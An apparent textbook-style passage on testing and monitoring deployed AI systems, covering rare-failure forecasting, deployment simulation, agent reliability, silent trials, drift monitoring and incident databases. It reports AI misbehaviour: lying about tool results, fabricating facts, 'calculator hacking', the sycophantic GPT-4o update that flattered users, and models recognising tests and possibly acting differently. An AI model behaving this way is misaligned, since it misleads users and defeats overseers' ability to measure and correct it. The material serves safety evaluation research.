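Testers can also overlook failures. When researchers report that a drug caused no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked. If the hospital's reviewers notice only half of the assistant's errors, a test in which they find none gives an upper bound on the error rate of 6/n instead of 3/n.

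### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Even when a test produces no failures, some conversations come closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a single refusal does not show that the chance is zero. Researchers can estimate the probability by sending the same query many times. They can calculate the probability of one exact answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it.

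A few unusual queries often carry most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n it often follows the pattern

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest values in the test and then extend the curve to a larger n.

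Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 2 percent of the time, even if the hospital never saw it in testing.

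Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter because they may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

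In most of these tests, the behaviour was one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key word. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even if no single query is especially dangerous, just as they do when an auditor keeps retrying. If each of 200,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 86 percent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the worst query. If 99.9 percent of test queries fall below some danger level, the chance that at least one of 500 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

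All these forecasts depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, as they would if attackers changed their approach after each refusal. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. The method is therefore useful for showing that a model with no failures in testing may still fail after release, but it is a poor basis for promising that a model is safe.

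### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the test itself more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
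3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

They applied this *deployment simulation* to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from hate speech to lying about the results of a tool. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

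The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts after release, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which exist for only nine of the 20 categories. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the Challenging Prompts. Over all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of these large changes.

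The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
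| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had more than tripled, which nobody could have known from the previous model. The forecast for fabricated facts would have led OpenAI to expect a large improvement, but the problem got worse.

### Where the simulation failed

The 92 percent is less decisive than it sounds. It represents 12 correct predictions out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because those prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Without these three cases, the totals are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, they are 20 and 16 correct predictions. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a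 factor of 1.5, and so cannot know which forecasts to trust more.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though Williams and colleagues had predicted it would. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, and a company that used it for every category would sometimes have done better to reuse the old rates.

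The worst error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change in the rate would have given 11.0, which is much closer. The same behaviour is also the main evidence that the audit in step three works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective test the audit would have caught it before release. The simulation could therefore detect the behaviour in one model and still badly misjudge how common it would be in a later one.

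To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. An accurate simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed in the categories with the largest errors. Most of the error therefore came from differences between the test software and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected what it believes was the main difference, but the forecasts in the table predate the correction.

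The method is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation requires.

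OpenAI was also studying its own models, with its own data and graders. Language models graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a kind of deception the graders cannot detect would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a failed hypothesis. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured their method, although they found it only after seeing the results. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private.

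Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Repeating the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With this data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64 percent of comparisons. An independent auditor could learn something from such predictions, but not enough to check a company's claim that a rate has fallen by a third.

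### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also go wrong because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. An assistant that refuses to reveal a patient's diagnosis to "Dr Test" might reveal it to a real caller.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

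A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases in tests of dangerous or deceptive behaviour, but in 0.018 percent of real conversations. On this measure and two others, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

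This is a strong argument for testing on real conversations. It is weaker evidence about a model that recognises a test without saying so in its written reasoning, because a search of that reasoning would miss the recognition. Traditional tests are also still needed for dangerous requests that real users almost never make.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Deployment simulation is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the hospital's booking agent searches for a free appointment, the simulation has to supply the result. An untested agent connected to the real calendar could cancel real operations.

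OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, about as often as if it had guessed.

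A simulation that looks real can still give the wrong failure rate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. But the figures for its successor, GPT-5.5, are forecasts, and there are no results after release to compare them with. All the sessions came from OpenAI staff, who probably use a coding agent differently from the company's customers.

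### Forecasts from the training data

Replaying conversations requires a finished model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures earlier in *Alignment Forecasting*, using the data developers plan to train on. Training on examples with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more widely. For example, if the hospital trained its assistant on letters that reassure patients regardless of their results, the assistant might also start agreeing with doctors who are wrong.

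The researchers trained 17 models on up to 32 sets of examples and measured 16 kinds of failure before and after, which gave more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will this training make this model more deceptive?" Their forecasting system uses a language model to score how strongly the examples encourage the failure in question and, separately, misbehaviour in general. A simple formula combines these scores with how often that failure appeared after earlier training runs and how often the model misbehaved before training.

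The formula was fitted on 12 weaker models. When tested on five stronger models with new sets of examples, it reached an AUC of 0.80. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. Leading language models that read some of the examples and guessed had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time.

The predicted probabilities themselves show a smaller gain. Their average squared error was 0.134. The answer was yes in only about 22 percent of the test cases, so forecasting 22 percent every time would have given an error of about 0.17. The forecast also gives the chance that a failure becomes more common, not how often it will occur in use.

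Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions and used only 1,000 examples per training run. When they removed suspicious examples from a real training set, the models usually gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers, but automated audits with Petri showed no clear benefit. The work received funding from OpenAI, and one of its four authors also worked on the deployment simulation. For now, the method may help developers decide which training data to inspect first, but a good forecast would be a poor reason to skip testing the finished model.

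### The same task five times

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks an agent completes, usually from one attempt at each. Two agents that both complete 90 percent of tasks can still differ in reliability. Suppose one always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, while the other has a 10 percent chance of failing at any task. A hospital could avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the tenth task, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it could fail at any of them.

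Repeated runs can distinguish an agent that always solves the same 90 percent of tasks and never solves the rest from one that has a 90 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the share it completes every time. With five attempts, the first agent scores 90 percent on both measures. The second scores almost 100 percent on pass@5 but only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, on pass^5. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never.

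In current models, the gap between completing a task once and completing it every time can be wide. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54 percent of one set of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31 percent all three times. A company that tried each of these tasks only once could easily misjudge how reliable the model is. On another set of 18 tasks, the model never succeeded, and more attempts would probably not help.

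Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers measured consistency as

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of successful attempts at task t. A task that an agent completes five times out of five contributes 1, and so does a task it fails five times. Four successes contribute 0.36 and three only 0.04. An agent that always fails would thus have perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

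Consistency stayed low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved considerably. The customer service tasks showed moderate gains and the research tasks almost none. Some aspects of reliability did improve, such as how well an agent's stated confidence matched its actual success.

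Rabanser and colleagues left violations of safety rules out of the overall score, because an average could hide catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. Their results come from two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools. A different set-up might give different results, so a hospital would need to run its own tasks repeatedly with its own software.

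### How small errors add up

The earlier calculation for an agent's 100-step task works for any number of steps n and any error rate per step ε. If the errors are again independent and the agent never corrects them, its chance of finishing without one is

P = (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | Almost 0 |
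| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

To complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, an agent needs about one-tenth the error rate per step. It can get there by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and correcting more of them. If it makes an error at 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 percent.

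Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the booking agent makes errors only in bookings that need an interpreter, which are one task in five, and errs at 5 percent of the steps in those bookings. Its average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but it completes about 80 percent of 100-step tasks without error, instead of the 37 percent expected if errors were independent. The failures all affect patients who need an interpreter. The hospital could learn this by running each kind of task repeatedly, but not from the average error rate.

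The formula is more useful for setting a target. To finish 95 percent of 100-step tasks without error, an agent can make an error on no more than about one step in 1,950. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 5,850 steps without an error to show that the agent meets this target, and those steps would have to resemble the agent's real work.

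## What catches the failures that testing missed?

Developers can catch some of the remaining failures by releasing an AI system in stages, monitoring it in use and keeping a way to withdraw it. The invented hospital could first run its sepsis alert without showing anyone the results, then switch it on in one department and keep checking its inputs and results. If something went wrong, staff would return to an older method while engineers looked for the cause.

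### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, a system processes live data but the people who make decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital, where a model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. On new patients between August and December 2020, it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

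The new patients were younger, and more of the diseased kidneys were on the right side. But adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A test on the stored images would not have revealed this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

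*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported statistics such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts about patients at the site. Health care has no formal guidelines for these trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the kidney researchers, wants them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

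A silent trial, also called a shadow-mode trial, can inform the decision to switch on an alert, although it cannot show how staff will react to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one whose results went into a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

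### Release to a few users

Developers can then release the system to a small share of its users, so that a fault harms fewer people. Suppose a company releases a new assistant to 1 percent of its customers, who have 10,000 conversations with it on the first day. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will appear about ten times that day, but one that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. The company may not see the rarer fault until everyone has the new version.

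Companies often choose these users at random and compare them with users of the old version. This method, called an *A/B test*, reveals a fault only if the fault changes something the company measures.

### What to monitor

After release, the hospital has to decide what to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops to divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are for the hypothetical alert.

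| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of sepsis cases the alert catches |
| Operations | Share of hourly runs that finish on time |
| Human factors | Time before a nurse opens an alert |
| Security | Attempts to alter patient data |
| Compliance | Whether the hospital keeps the records the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Growth in antibiotic use across the region |

Workshop participants agreed that monitoring was needed but complained that they lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to do about an abnormal result. It can also be unclear who is responsible, and *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews about this problem in hospitals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical models. The hospital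 should therefore decide before release who checks each figure and at what value that person must act.

### Changes in the inputs

The fastest check compares the system's current inputs with those from an earlier period, because it doesn't require anyone to know which patients had sepsis. The hospital could sort lactate results into bands and calculate

D = ½ Σ_b |p_b − q_b|

Here p_b is the share of results in band b during the earlier period, and q_b is the share this week. D is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose 70 percent of results used to be normal, 20 percent raised and 10 percent dangerous. If the laboratory changes its units and every value becomes nine times smaller, all the results will look normal, and D will jump to 0.3. An engineer could notice the jump within a day.

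A change in the inputs does not always make a system worse. The joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

An input check monitors only P(x), so it can flag a harmless change. During a school holiday, the department may see many more children with broken arms, but the alert may correctly give almost all of them low scores. An input check can also miss a failure. When a new drug changed the best treatment for some cancers, Watson's recommendations became outdated, but an input check would not have detected this because the patients had not changed.

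*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tests ways to detect data drift, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. It compares old and new X-rays by image content and by the outputs of a model that checks for 14 conditions. A method combining the two detected a change during the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUC stayed about the same.

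Sensitivity varied in ways that the researchers could not fully explain. The method detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30 percent increase in patients over 65. Sensitivity also depended on the number of images. With 4,000 X-rays in each set, the method detected a 40 percent increase in male patients, but with 500 its results never reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The hypothetical emergency department would need four weeks to see 4,000 patients, so a subtle change could go unnoticed for that long.

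False alarms are also a problem. A hospital that tested 20 independent inputs every week at the usual 5 percent threshold would average one false alarm a week even if nothing had changed. Engineers could learn to ignore the warnings, as nurses learn to ignore alerts.

### Late and missing answers

To measure performance directly, the hospital needs to know who had sepsis. Blood cultures can take days, and a patient sent home may fall ill and go to another hospital. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct labels are often late, costly or unavailable after a system is deployed.

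Doctors could review a random sample of records instead, but missed cases are hard to find this way. In an ordinary week, the alert does not fire for 880 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis. A doctor who reviewed 100 of these records each week would find about one missed case a week on average, and none in three weeks out of ten. The doctor would need months to notice that the alert had started to miss 15 cases a week instead of 10.

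A hospital can also check the software against a substitute for the right answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, suggests using the radiologist's final report. This is practical, but a radiologist who saw the software's answer before writing the report may have copied its mistake, and the comparison would then miss it.

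### Treatment that changes the outcome

Even when the outcome is known, it may no longer show whether the alert was right. Of the 120 patients for whom the alert fires each week, 40 will develop sepsis unless treated. Suppose early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 15 of them. The records will then show 25 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so the share of false alarms appears to rise from 67 to 79 percent. The share of recorded cases that the alert catches falls from 80 to 71 percent (25 of 35). The alert looks worse because it has helped patients, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a "victim of its own success".

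The hospital can't reliably avoid this problem by looking only at untreated patients. If doctors treated all 120 patients with an alert, the only cases in the untreated group would be the 10 the alert missed, and the alert's catch rate would appear to be zero.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found a way to use untreated patients anyway. Instead of measuring an overall rate, they compare untreated patients who have the same score at different times. Doctors tend to treat those who look sickest, so the untreated ones are healthier than average, but this does not matter if the difference stays the same:

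E[Y | q] − E[Y | q, untreated] = h(q)

Y is the outcome a patient would have without treatment, q is the score, and h(q) is a gap that may depend on the score but not on the date. Suppose 19 percent of all patients with scores from 60 to 79 would develop sepsis without treatment, but only 9 percent of those whom doctors leave untreated do. The hospital never observes the 19 percent, but if the rate among untreated patients rises from 9 to 14 percent, it can infer that the risk at these scores has also risen by 5 points, because the gap does not change over time.

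This inference fails if doctors change how they choose whom to treat, for example because they come to trust the alert. If they treat every patient with a high score, there will be no untreated high-scoring patients to compare them with. Feng and colleagues used simulations to explore how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has become worse. On real data, their method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a model that predicted nausea after surgery and had not been retrained. A version that they kept retraining stayed accurate.

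A silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the alert. A randomised trial can also measure the benefit to patients. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) suggests switching the alert on for one group, suppressing it for another and comparing how the patients fare. The hospital could do this when it first introduces the alert, but withholding the alert later would be hard to justify if it had already proved useful.

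The timing of the scores also matters, because later scores can reflect what clinicians already suspect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the reported accuracy of Epic's sepsis model fell from 87 to 63 percent when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

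### Monitoring by subgroup

An overall figure can stay the same while results for some patients get much worse. Suppose 10 of the 50 weekly sepsis cases are in patients who take beta-blockers. The alert catches 5 of these and 35 of the other 40, or 40 in total. After an update, it catches 2 of the 10 and 38 of the other 40, which is still 40 in total.

Kore and colleagues saw a similar effect. When they increased the share of X-rays from one hospital site, the model's average scores changed by less than 3 percent, but scores for some individual diseases changed more. The hospital should therefore track each group's rate as well as the average and the gap between groups.

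Small groups make this difficult. In its second silent trial, the kidney model found all the girls' kidneys that needed surgery, but there were only six. A model with a true detection rate of only 61 percent for girls would still find all six about 5 percent of the time. The hospital can combine several months of data for a small group, but it will then take longer to notice a change.

### When the software should not decide

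A system can also *abstain*, leaving uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the hospital lets the software order blood cultures on its own for every patient who scores 60 or more. An error is either a missed sepsis case or a needless order.

| Score | Patients per week | Patients with sepsis | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 760 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 to 59 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 to 79 | 80 | 15 | 65 |
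| 80 or more | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Most errors occur at scores between 60 and 79, so the hospital could send those patients to a doctor. If c is the share of cases the software decides, e_s its error rate on them and e_d the doctor's error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is

e = c · e_s + (1 − c) · e_d

Suppose the doctor is wrong about 10 percent of the patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it.

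| Scores sent to the doctor | Share of patients | Missed cases | Needless orders | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 10 | 80 | 9.0 percent |
| 60 to 79 | 8 percent | 11.5 | 21.5 | 3.3 percent |
| 40 to 79 | 20 percent | 5.2 | 32.8 | 3.8 percent |

The narrower range gives the lowest error rate, but it increases missed cases because the doctor overlooks some patients for whom the software would have ordered cultures. The wider range is probably better for patients, since a missed case does far more harm than a needless blood test. With the wider range, a doctor would also have reviewed the man on beta-blockers, who scored 41, and the patient with the missing lactate result, who scored 52. This range requires about 29 reviews a day.

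Abstention works only if most of the software's errors fall in the range of scores it hands over to the doctor. The doctor would never see the three patients with sepsis who scored below 40.

The hospital also needs a *fallback* for when the software cannot be trusted at all. If the laboratory link fails and the software abstains for everyone, a doctor would have to review about 143 patients a day. Nurses could instead use a simpler method, such as a checklist of pulse, temperature and blood pressure, until engineers restore the link, provided they have practised using it.

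### Whether people catch the software's errors

The calculation above assumes that the doctor thinks independently. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Suppose the doctor simply accepts the software's suggestion in a random half of the cases with scores from 40 to 79. The overall error rate then rises from 3.8 to 6.4 percent, which cancels half the benefit of the review.

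Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that these policies assume people can do this well, although research suggests they often cannot. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He would instead require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

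Cases from earlier sections fit his argument. Idaho's appeal staff believed they lacked the authority and expertise to overrule a formula, and Uber's operator was watching a television show when her car failed to brake. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

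Such response rates do not measure how many errors people catch, because people are right to ignore false alarms. Nurses in the emergency departments passed on about 55 percent of alerts, and the rest may have been false alarms or alerts for patients they missed. A hospital could measure its reviewers' performance more directly by giving them a mix of past cases in which the software was known to be right or wrong. It could also test whether they do better when they record their own judgment before seeing the software's.

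### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had looked useful individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

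Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

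A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up, and users may well do so more often when a model flatters them. Testing more users would only have made the company more confident in a misleading result.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | All users have it |
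| Sunday 27 | The company concludes that something is wrong and changes the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Users made the fault public through widespread reports, including examples of the model supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI had also been monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the fault.

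OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These plans are sensible responses to the failure, but they come from the company's own account, which includes no results.

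The quick change to the instructions reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full *rollback*, the return to an earlier version, which requires a working copy of that version. If the hospital's booking agent cancels 30 operations before anyone notices, a rollback will not put them back in the calendar. The hospital would need a log of the agent's actions to find and reverse the cancellations.

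### Learning from incidents

After a failure, investigators look for its cause and add it to the hazard analysis so that engineers can test for it next time. Organisations can also learn from others' failures through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. By September 21, 2026, the database had reached incident number 1697 and report number 7977. There are more reports than incidents because one incident can have several reports. These are ID numbers, so the exact totals may differ.

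In one of the latest entries, software that transcribed Australian patient Rebecca Green's appointment with a urologist reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The hospital could add this failure to the FMEA of its record-summarising assistant and, as a check, have patients read the summary before a doctor relies on it. Engineers could also test the assistant on conversations that never mention drugs and see whether the summaries do.

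The database is far less useful for estimating how often such errors occur. The number of failures it records is roughly

reports = N · p · r

where N is the number of times people use AI systems, p is the chance that a use leads to a failure, and r is the share of failures that reach the database. If use doubles and journalists become three times as likely to cover a failure, the number of reports will rise sixfold even if the systems are exactly as reliable as before.

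The latest entries show how much r matters. Two of the five on the front page in September 2026 concerned police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. One of those stories dated from October 2022, but the database listed it only in September 2026, so a count by listing date would make it look recent. Both cases involve deliberate misuse by a person, which another database might leave out. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each incident database has its own criteria, and one of their workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage.

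A sepsis alert that misses patients may never make the news, because the patients' families do not know that an alert should have appeared. Harm spread over thousands of people can also be too small to notice in any one case.

Official schemes avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to report. In 2021, for example, the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Such schemes can include incidents that no journalist would cover, but they apply only to the industries and kinds of event named in the rules. Some companies may also look for reportable events more thoroughly than others. Even with a complete list of crashes, nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars have driven.

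The hospital can therefore use the Australian case to justify adding a row to its FMEA, but not to choose the occurrence score. To choose the score, it would have to check a random sample of its own assistant's summaries against recordings of the appointments and count the errors.

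## How well do these practices work?

Hazard analyses and red teams often find plausible failures that nobody had considered. There is much less evidence that two teams would find the same failures, or that the search reduces harm to people.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do independent teams agree? | Two teams analyse the same alert and compare their results |
| Does the practice find failures that later occur? | Staff compare the results with the next year's incidents |
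| Does it change the design? | Engineers record what they changed because of it |
| Does harm fall? | Researchers compare patients at hospitals that use the practice with patients at hospitals that do not |

A practice that passes one test may fail another. Two teams can agree because they overlook the same dangers, and a list of real dangers does not protect anyone if the engineers never read it.

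### Two teams, 17 failures in common

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two FMEAs that separate teams carried out in 2009 at two hospitals in the same English health service trust. The teams, 14 people in all, examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their severity, detection and risk priority number (RPN) scores also differed markedly, so the two teams would have tackled different problems first.

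The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total number of failures N is about

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

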